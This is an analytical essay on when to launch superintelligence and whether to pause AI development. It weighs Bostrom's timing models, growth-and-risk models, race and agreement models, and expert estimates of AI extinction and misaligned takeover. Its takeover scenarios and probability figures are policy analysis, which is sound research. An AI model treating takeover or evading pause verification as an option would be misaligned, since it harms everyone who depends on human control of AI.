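During a very long wait, a pandemic or a nuclear war could wipe out humanity, which a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented. Such dangers are state risks, which build up with the time spent at a given level of technology. The danger of launching a superintelligence is a transition risk, which comes from moving to a new level.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which Bostrom cites as earlier work on timing from the impersonal perspective, weighs one against the other. Let r be the yearly hazard of extinction from causes other than the launch. The launch risk starts at p and falls at a rate s, as in Bostrom's model, and a successful launch ends all danger of extinction. The chance of reaching a good future by launching after t years is then:

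W(t) = e^(−rt) × (1 − pe^(−st)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Per year of delay, the chance of success rises by sp. But humanity also has a chance r of dying out first, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is r(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile while sp > r(1 − p), which gives:

p > r/(r + s).

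This is Bostrom's condition, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s), with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of the death rate of individuals. That risk may be a small fraction of 1 percent, whereas individuals die at 2.5 percent a year in Bostrom's model. The table shows the highest launch risk worth accepting.

| Yearly extinction risk from other causes (r) | s = 0.02 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
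| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 33% | 9% | 3% |
| Bostrom's model, existing people only | 54% | 19% | 7% |

The yearly risk of 0.1 percent, which adds up to about 10 percent over a century, is only an illustration. The right figure depends on how safe the world would be without advanced AI. A government that cared mainly about its own country's survival might use a higher figure. If it thought the country had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, it would launch at a risk of 9 percent, about nine times the level that would be best for humanity.

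The impersonal view favours a long wait only while waiting keeps making AI safer, so the model does not support a permanent ban. If safety stopped improving, s would be zero and the threshold would be 100 percent for any r above zero. A constant yearly danger eventually kills everyone, so even a very risky launch would be better than never launching.

If future generations count, with r at 0.1 percent and s at 0.10, the best delay for a starting risk of 5 percent is 16 years, compared with zero if only existing people count. The best delay rises from 3.5 months to 30 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 9.5 years to 39 years for 50 percent. At 50 percent, waiting 39 years raises the chance of a good future to 95 percent, compared with 80 percent after 9.5 years.

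Much of that improvement would come with losses for people alive today. With the long wait, 62 percent of them would die before the launch at Bostrom's death rate, and their average remaining lifespan would be about 545 years, compared with 700 years for an immediate launch and about 900 for the 9.5-year wait. Bostrom's death rate is too high for the first few decades, so the long wait might still leave them better off than an immediate launch, but a shorter wait would be better for them.

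Counting future generations also undermines Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and pause there. In that model, ten more years of research before AGI would remove about 40 percent of the risk. At an r of 0.1 percent, they would add about a 1 percent chance of extinction from other causes, so the extra decade is worthwhile if the launch risk would otherwise be above about 2.5 percent. The pause after AGI also becomes much longer. On Bostrom's schedule of slowing safety progress, a starting risk of 50 percent justifies a pause of 1.3 years for the sake of existing people. Under the impersonal condition, it justifies about 78 years, because waiting is worthwhile until the risk is below 5 percent, even in the final stage, when the risk falls by 2 percent a year.

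### When patience favours risk

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk worth accepting, depending on how AI affects the death rate. Jones tested this by lowering the discount rate net of births, ρ − b, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent in the model where the planner either launches AI now or never does. With infinite consumption and the curvature of utility (γ) at 2, the highest risk worth accepting fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rose from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI halves it.

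The fall in the threshold is the more intuitive result, because ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to the upper limit of utility even without AI, and a patient planner doesn't mind waiting. Total welfare is about 1,234 without AI and 1,273 with it. AI therefore adds only about 3 percent, and the planner should not accept a risk of more than about 3 percent to get it. As the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, approaches zero, the threshold does too.

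Longer lives reverse the result because the death rate is part of the effective discount rate. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year lowers the effective rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent. Dividing the maximum utility of 7 by 0.0005 gives a total welfare of 14,000, more than eleven times the total without AI. With the original discounting, the same medical progress lowers the effective rate only from 2 to 1.5 percent, so welfare rises by much less.

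Population growth explains part of the threshold of over 90 percent, because fewer deaths make the model's population grow faster forever. Jones tests whether this matters by imagining a world in which the number of births per year is fixed, everyone lives equally long, and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones concludes that faster population growth is not important to the result. A high threshold doesn't require it, but the rise from 50 to over 90 percent does, because when births are fixed, doubling the length of equally good lives can at most double welfare.

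These thresholds also apply to a choice between launching AI and never having it. A permanent ban would deny longer lives to every future generation, while a pause would delay them by a few years. If the risk falls at an s of 0.10, the same patient planner should wait whenever the risk is above about 5 percent. So a planner who would accept a 90 percent risk to avoid a permanent ban should still support a pause when the risk is 10 percent.

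### Is it wrong to count only existing people?

Bostrom had already contrasted the two views in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper argues that someone who cares only about existing people should balance safety against speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit. If none of them would live that long anyway, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that some people alive today would live to benefit below about 1 percent. The 2026 paper works out the case in which people alive today do live to benefit.

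One objection to Bostrom's paper concerns footnote 21, which says that the risk in the models could also be the expected fraction of the population that dies. A commenter on LessWrong, the web forum where Bostrom posted the paper, asked what this implies for the launch-or-never model, whose threshold is 97 percent. If AI were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life, the average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they could expect without AI. Launching would therefore narrowly pass the model's test, although almost everyone would call it mass murder.

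The second step of the objection is to compare a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97 percent of people. Both give existing people the same average lifespan, but in the second case about 250 million people would survive and could rebuild and have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore think the gamble is worse, and should reject it if they would reject the certain deaths.

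Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. It leaves out how benefits are distributed and how much people value very long lives, so the paper goes on to other models. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. A lottery would also create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

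These replies give good reasons to treat the massacre differently from the gamble, but they don't fully answer the second step. The later models also allow large risks. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model would come when it was still about 32 percent. Someone who knowingly launched a system with that chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to advance. Jones's model also treats a risk to everyone as equivalent to the certain death of a corresponding fraction of people. If future people count at all, this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy.

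Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, rejects Bostrom's whole approach because it counts only people alive today and measures their interests by length and quality of life, leaving out most of what they want. Häggström is alive today and cares about future generations, but the calculation omits that preference. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing the opposite.

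Häggström also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Calculating what is in people's interests can't replace getting their permission. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient can refuse the operation even if it would probably lengthen their life, but launching superintelligence would be a single decision for everyone, including people who would have refused.

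Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown any reckless policy, by saying it is merely what the person-affecting view implies. Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse that view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can make progress by examining one part at a time. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but set it aside because the paper was already long. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't justify using the resulting delays as policy advice, and Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

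Bostrom also argues that governments act more as if they want to benefit current citizens than as if everyone who might ever live counts equally. They spend much less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on services for people alive now. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive stays happy. The researcher Jan Kulveit made the related point that existing people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. A person-affecting view that counted those wishes could favour much longer waits than Bostrom's models do.

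### What can be said against the impersonal view

Some philosophers and altruists see no duty to create happy people, particularly while existing people are suffering, because someone who is never born doesn't exist to be worse off. Defenders of this person-affecting view in the LessWrong discussion denied that it is selfish, since someone who holds it may care about every stranger now alive.

The impersonal view can also require enormous sacrifices of existing people for tiny changes in probability. By the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, a six-month pause that led to 15 million additional deaths would be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by one in two billion, which would save about four of today's people on average. Many people would reject this trade even if they think future generations matter greatly, particularly because nobody can estimate such small changes in risk.

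The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the future is likely to be so long. According to Harris's *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if existential risk is severe, reducing it is important but not overwhelmingly so. A civilization that keeps facing high risks probably won't last long, so saving it from one danger gains less. If humanity still faced a 0.1 percent risk of extinction every year after a successful launch, it could expect to last about 1,000 more years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth about 10 years of delay instead of 10 million.

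If Thorstad's argument is right, the stakes are much lower, but the threshold for waiting is no higher. Suppose the yearly extinction risk after a successful launch is h, and life is equally good before and after. Waiting is then better if p > (r − h)/(r + s), a lower threshold than before because AI now offers less protection from other dangers. If life is better after the launch, the threshold rises, but never above r/(r + s). Lasting danger therefore weakens the case for asking existing people to make sacrifices, but it doesn't give future people a reason to want an earlier launch.

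### Combining the two views

Someone unsure which view is right can first check where the two agree, as they would with experts who give different estimates of p. With s at 0.10 and r at 0.1 percent, both views favour waiting if the risk is above 19 percent and launching if it is below 1 percent. They disagree when the risk is between those figures, and they also disagree about how long to wait.

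Averaging the two views is difficult because it requires a common unit. If that unit is the number of lives, the 10²³ people who could live in the supercluster outweigh today's 8 billion, even for someone who thinks the impersonal view is very unlikely to be right. One way to prevent this is to assign, under each view, a score of 1 to certain success today and 0 to immediate extinction. If the two scores get equal weight, the risk threshold for launching immediately is about 11 percent. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is about 17 years, compared with 9.5 and 39 years under the separate views. These results depend on the choice of scale, and neither view provides a way to compare its units with the other's.

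A commenter on Bostrom's post suggested a rule that avoids the comparison. Existing people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and the launch would be delayed as long as that allowed. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and an s of 0.10, this lengthens the wait from 9.5 to about 20 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 7 percent. Life expectancy falls from about 900 to 810 years. With r at 0.1 percent, the chance of a good future rises from 80 to 91 percent, compared with 95 percent for a 39-year wait. Future generations gain this much from a modest loss to existing people because life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, while the risk is still falling quickly.

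Bostrom mentions another possibility, a "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates who bargain. Someone who found the impersonal view twice as likely to be right could give it twice as many seats. Delegates can concede what they care about less. Those for the impersonal view could agree to heavy spending on ordinary medicine in return for a longer wait, and the spending would keep more of today's people alive until the launch. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay for existing people. It would therefore bring the two views closer on how long to wait, although such progress has been slow.

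## Can a pause raise the risk it is meant to lower?

In the models so far, the world can wait indefinitely, and the risk from AI falls while it waits. Either assumption may be wrong. Other dangers can build up during a pause, and a country that stops training may only give the lead to one that continues.

### The danger of standing still

Halving the speed of progress doubles the time the world spends at each level of technology, and so doubles state risk, the risk that builds up over time from dangers such as nuclear war. Slower progress need not raise transition risk, the risk of moving to a new technology, because the world still takes each step only once.

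Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The total hazard humanity faces is:

∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Total risk is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent at that level, summed over all levels. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough, quicker progress means less total risk. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Catastrophe is also certain after a permanent stop, because the hazard then stays at its present level instead of falling towards zero.

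The hazard might fall as people get richer, because they gain less from an extra dollar and so spend more on safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, new technology always adds danger, but a planner can give up consumption to reduce it. The planner gives up nothing at first, so the hazard rises, but later gives up enough to make it fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution. The hazard falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the curvature of utility (γ) is above 1, which most economists assume.

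In one numerical example, the risk of existential catastrophe is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology for six months would lower it by about 0.03 points. A short pause that cut the risk from AI by a tenth of a point would more than offset that loss.

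*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, revised 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. Slowing growth below that rate reduces consumption and increases total risk.

The best speed of technological progress depends on how it affects transition risk. Suppose the yearly hazard from new technology is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. The transition risk over a given stretch of technology is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1), because going faster also shortens the time spent on that stretch. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, speed makes no difference to this risk, but if ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk.

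If ζ is 2, and the next stretch of progress at today's speed carries a state risk of 1 percent and a transition risk of 4 percent, halving the speed would make each about 2 percent and lower the total from 5 to 4 percent. At a quarter of today's speed, the state risk would be 4 percent and the transition risk 1 percent, so the total would be back at 5 percent. At even slower speeds the total would keep rising, because state risk grows without limit as speed approaches zero. According to the 2025 paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

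The safest speed can be above zero and still well below the present one, as in this example. A temporary pause followed by normal progress is one way to lower the average speed, although 2PM, a business newsletter, treats the example as a case against slowing down.

Safety spending can also make faster progress safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any ζ up to 5, with the parameters of their example. They warn that this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Protective equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for each laboratory. Testing AI models seems more like protective equipment, because every new model needs its own tests.

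### Does the argument apply to AI alone?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up by the same amount. They give a counterexample in which only dangerous technology speeds up. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is dangerous technology and the denominator represents safety measures that improve with calendar time. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over time is finite and humanity may survive. If A alone is sped up so that it grows faster than 1 + t, catastrophe becomes certain.

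A pause on frontier training is closer to a targeted measure than to a general slowdown, because safety research, medicine and the use of existing models can all continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves accept well-targeted measures against risk that do little to slow general progress.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI can replace human labor, it will drive most innovation, so pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880. This is a strong objection to a moratorium lasting decades, but a much weaker one to a pause of a few months, during which most of the economy would carry on as before.

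Another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, raises the opposite worry, that growth means "climbing the risk mountain" if the risk is low today and AI is about to make it very high. In the state-risk model, hurrying would still be right, since it shortens the time spent at high risk. Slowing down makes sense only if the extra time lowers that risk, which depends on how productive safety research is.

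The wealth argument also depends on someone being able to choose safety for everyone. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of conquest can lead a society to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich it becomes.

### Racing companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes its AGI less likely to be catastrophic. If more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

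Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A binding pause might then give them an outcome they want but can't reach by stopping alone. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A cap on computing power could therefore make AI more dangerous in some markets and safer in others.

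### Racing countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower. The leader already has an AI that can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind.

Each country's AI carries a state risk from the models in use and a step risk from training stronger ones. Safety research lowers both. A year of this research at the leader's normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64 percent, while the follower learns half as fast. Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI if development runs at full speed. The results are useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts.

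If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. It gets 81 percent of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and there is less left to absorb as it gets closer. With constant speeds, the catch-up time is:

T = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a),

where G is the gap in capability, d is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by absorbing methods, and a is the speed of its own research. Better security at the leader's laboratories would lower d. In the full model, halving d lengthens the leader's longest safe pause from 12 to about 15 months.

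The table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for instance by intervening to defend itself. The last column drops that assumption.

| Policy | First to finish ends the danger | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
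| Leader alone pauses for 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | not reported |
| Leader keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

A 12-month pause by the leader alone is nearly as good as one by both countries. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, because a leader that paused alone for more than a year would lose its lead. But if the follower later finishes its own AI with weaker safety research, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

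Lifland and colleagues proposed the risk ceiling and the restriction to older models among other options for the United States. Both reduce the risk from the leader's AI alone, from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. But global risk rises in the middle column because these rules slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most powerful. The follower then gets close, and the world has two very dangerous programs instead of one. Of all the policies in the table, these two most clearly raise the risk they are meant to lower, though only if finishing first ends the danger.

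### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. A follower that secretly resumed training at the start of the pause would catch up in 12 months. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

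Gan's example gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. A country can't expect to gain by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. As the time available to detect cheating shrinks, countries need more monitoring to reach that chance. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

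By these figures a 36-month pause would break down about halfway through. A 24-month pause could probably last, because towards the end the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Other assumptions move the date a good deal:

- Halving the cost of monitoring would let the 36-month pause run its course, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.
- Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and verifying it, would extend the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months.
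- A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

These payoffs assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses the model's own figure of 80 percent instead, countries have more reason to agree to a pause, but the agreement is harder to enforce. The leader would rather let a country that cheats get ahead than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

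The time limit also depends on how much a temporary lead is worth. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen AI, but the leader still finishes first after resuming training. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

### Other ways a pause could misfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Supporters can respond by planning a later pause. As Gan describes it, Plan A would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. *Pacing the Frontier* calls on governments to prepare the tools for a pause now, whenever they end up using them. Waiting is risky, though, because nobody may recognise the last safe moment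 to stop.

A pause could also push work underground, to less careful countries, or into military programs exempt from the rules. Plan A proposes to prevent this through verification, with each side declaring its chips, inspectors auditing data centers, and training allowed only in audited clusters. Bostrom grants that an international ban covering all frontier systems might avoid the shift to military work. He finds a pause by a single company with a clear lead relatively attractive, since it needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up, but such leads are currently only a few months.

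Chips and better algorithms could pile up during a pause and make progress explosive afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares would prevent this by also banning the computing infrastructure and the research on algorithms. In Gan's model, chips do accumulate, but a long joint pause still lowers the risk. After a 36-month pause, the leader would make 18 months' worth of progress in 3.6 months, five times as fast. The model assumes that this speed doesn't make each step more dangerous (ζ = 1). If ζ were 2, the risk of each step would be up to about five times as high at the same level of safety knowledge. About a year and a half of safety research would offset that at Gan's rate of learning. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, the buildup is a serious objection to a long pause.

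A pause that becomes permanent may be the most harmful failure. Bostrom compares a world that keeps postponing AI to a swimmer who balks at cold water and decides each day to go in tomorrow. Even without procrastination, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. Supporters of pacing reply that they want a temporary measure. Dean Ball, who signed the pacing statement, says in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the intended speed is still much faster than today's. Plan A also sets a restart date of 2040, whereas a ban that ends only when scientists agree that AI is safe could become permanent.

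In Bostrom's basic model, the value of a pause depends heavily on how likely it is to become permanent. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait raises life expectancy from 700 to about 900 years, while a permanent ban would lower it to 40. The wait is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 23 percent. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait adds only about ten months of life, and a 1-in-1,300 chance of the wait becoming permanent would cancel that gain.

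Bostrom fears that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. Supporters can reply that inspectors would watch large data centers, not people, and Gan points out that the United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on nuclear weapons. Bostrom himself thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest centers are idle. This answer works for a pause of a few years, but enforcement would become far more intrusive or fail if a dangerous AI could one day run on consumer hardware.

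Some of the other harms come from campaigning for a pause, such as violence by extremists or AI companies uniting to play down the risk. Bostrom notes that a failed campaign could also help, because governments might fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

### Adding the danger of the wait to the threshold

A pause also prolongs the world's exposure to existing AI, to other weapons and to rivals that haven't stopped. Let b be the yearly chance that one of these dangers kills everyone during the wait, and suppose that a successful launch would end it. People then die at a rate of m0 + b before the launch, so the condition for waiting becomes:

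p > (m0 + b − m1)/(m0 + b + s).

When s is 0.10 and b is 1 percent, the threshold is 0.0343/0.135, or about 25 percent, compared with 19 percent when b is zero. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay falls from 9.5 to 6.8 years. The table gives the threshold for other values of b, using both Bostrom's death rate and the current one.

| Yearly danger during the wait (b) | Threshold, death rate 2.5% | Threshold, death rate 0.76% |
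|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 14% |
| 5% | 42% | 36% |

Only dangers that the launch would remove count towards b in this way. If a 1 percent yearly danger continued after the launch, the threshold with Bostrom's death rate would be 18 percent, slightly lower than with no danger, because people would gain less from a successful launch.

For nuclear war and pandemics, 0.1 percent is a more common figure than 1 percent, and it barely changes the threshold. Rivals could change it much more. When Gan's leader pauses alone for a year, the follower's AI accounts for 10 of the 29 percentage points of risk. Spread over about two years, those 10 points come to roughly 5 percent a year, enough to raise the threshold from 19 to 42 percent. An agreement that stopped the follower too would remove most of that increase for as long as both sides kept to it.

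## What probabilities do experts give?

Applying a risk threshold of 19 or 25 percent requires an estimate of p, the probability that launching advanced AI now kills everyone. Published estimates of the danger range from below 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent, but few are estimates of p itself. Experts have said much less about s, the rate at which waiting would lower the risk.

### AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey. In the fall of 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) replied. The team asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" using three wordings, and no respondent saw more than one.

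| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more.

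Such a disaster cannot be more likely to come from losing control of AI than from AI of any kind, yet the median estimates were 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI of any kind. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. In another question, respondents were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. That assumption should raise the risk, but the mean for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was only 9 percent. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The difference between the two medians therefore means little.

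About 150 people answered each extinction question in the 2022 round of the survey, and the medians were the same. They stayed the same even though the researchers' combined forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 over the same period. AI Impacts, which organises the survey, ran another round in 2024 and describes the results in its *FAQ* as "coming soon".

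### Forecasters and prominent individuals

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. To bring in that skill, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Ezra Karger of the institute says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent. Each group's figure for extinction from AI alone cannot be higher than its total.

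The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions against what happened. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it most. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 1 percent estimate less weight, though someone who misjudges a benchmark score can still be right about extinction.

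*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's current project, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The institute asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress.

In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. Gan cites this as a lower alternative to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, which is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. That transition would take about 18 months. Lifland and colleagues offer the 75 percent "for the sake of example", but it is close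 to what Lifland believes. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Lifland, in estimates for *AI 2040*, gives a near-full-speed race a 25 percent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover.

Individuals' estimates are more extreme in both directions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent, Yudkowsky above 95 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, below 0.01 percent. Two other pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are at 20 percent and 10 to 20 percent, respectively. Amodei's figure is 10 to 25 percent. These people were not answering the same question, and some mean only extinction while others include permanent disempowerment.

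### Why the estimates are hard to compare

| Estimate | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | None | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | None | 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% (medians) |
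| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | None | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | About 18 months | Full-speed development | 75% |

An AI that took over might leave people alive. If half of all takeovers killed everyone, Samotsvety's 25 percent chance of takeover would imply a 12.5 percent chance of extinction. The panel's event includes catastrophes in which 10 percent of people die and the rest recover, but excludes takeovers in which nobody dies. Which event p should refer to depends partly on ethics. Permanent disempowerment may be nearly as bad as extinction to someone who cares about humanity's long-term future, but not in a model that counts only years of life.

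Estimates also differ in whether they assume that advanced AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner separate the chance of human extinction this century from the chance of extinction once transformative AI exists. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 5 percent, thinks only transformative AI could cause it, and sees a 50 percent chance that such AI arrives this century. That implies a 10 percent chance of extinction if it arrives. The 10 percent figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to launch such an AI, because the AI would already exist.

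The panel's answers show how much such a condition can matter. The slow scenario has AI as a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and the rapid one has AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
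|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert with the median views would put the risk by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. If that expert also gave rapid progress a 25 percent chance and slow progress a 75 percent chance, their overall estimate would be 4 percent. A journalist could truthfully quote the expert at 2, 4 or 10 percent, but the 10 percent figure is the most relevant to a decision about launching very capable AI.

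Many forecasts also include a guess about what governments will do. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10 percent of humanity. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 10 percent and sees a 50 percent chance that governments will take a measure that halves the risk. The risk is then 13.3 percent without the measure and 6.7 percent with it. Using 10 percent as the risk of going ahead would count part of the benefit of regulation that has not yet been adopted.

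MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey with the University of Queensland in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They thought 18 of the 24 had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome without action, but only five did with pragmatic measures (University of Queensland, 2026). "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so these figures are not estimates of p. They do show that the experts expect a policy response to make a large difference.

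Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question very like Grace's to the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, about ten times the AI researchers' 5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the question added a note about AI being "unimpeded", so the gap reflects both the audience and the wording. Grace's survey could have a milder self-selection problem, since 85 percent of the people invited did not reply.

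### From answers to a credal set

The simplest credal set includes every estimate anyone has given. It runs from less than 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent, which is barely more informative than having no estimates. Almost any threshold for pausing would fall inside that range, and two people's estimates would determine its endpoints.

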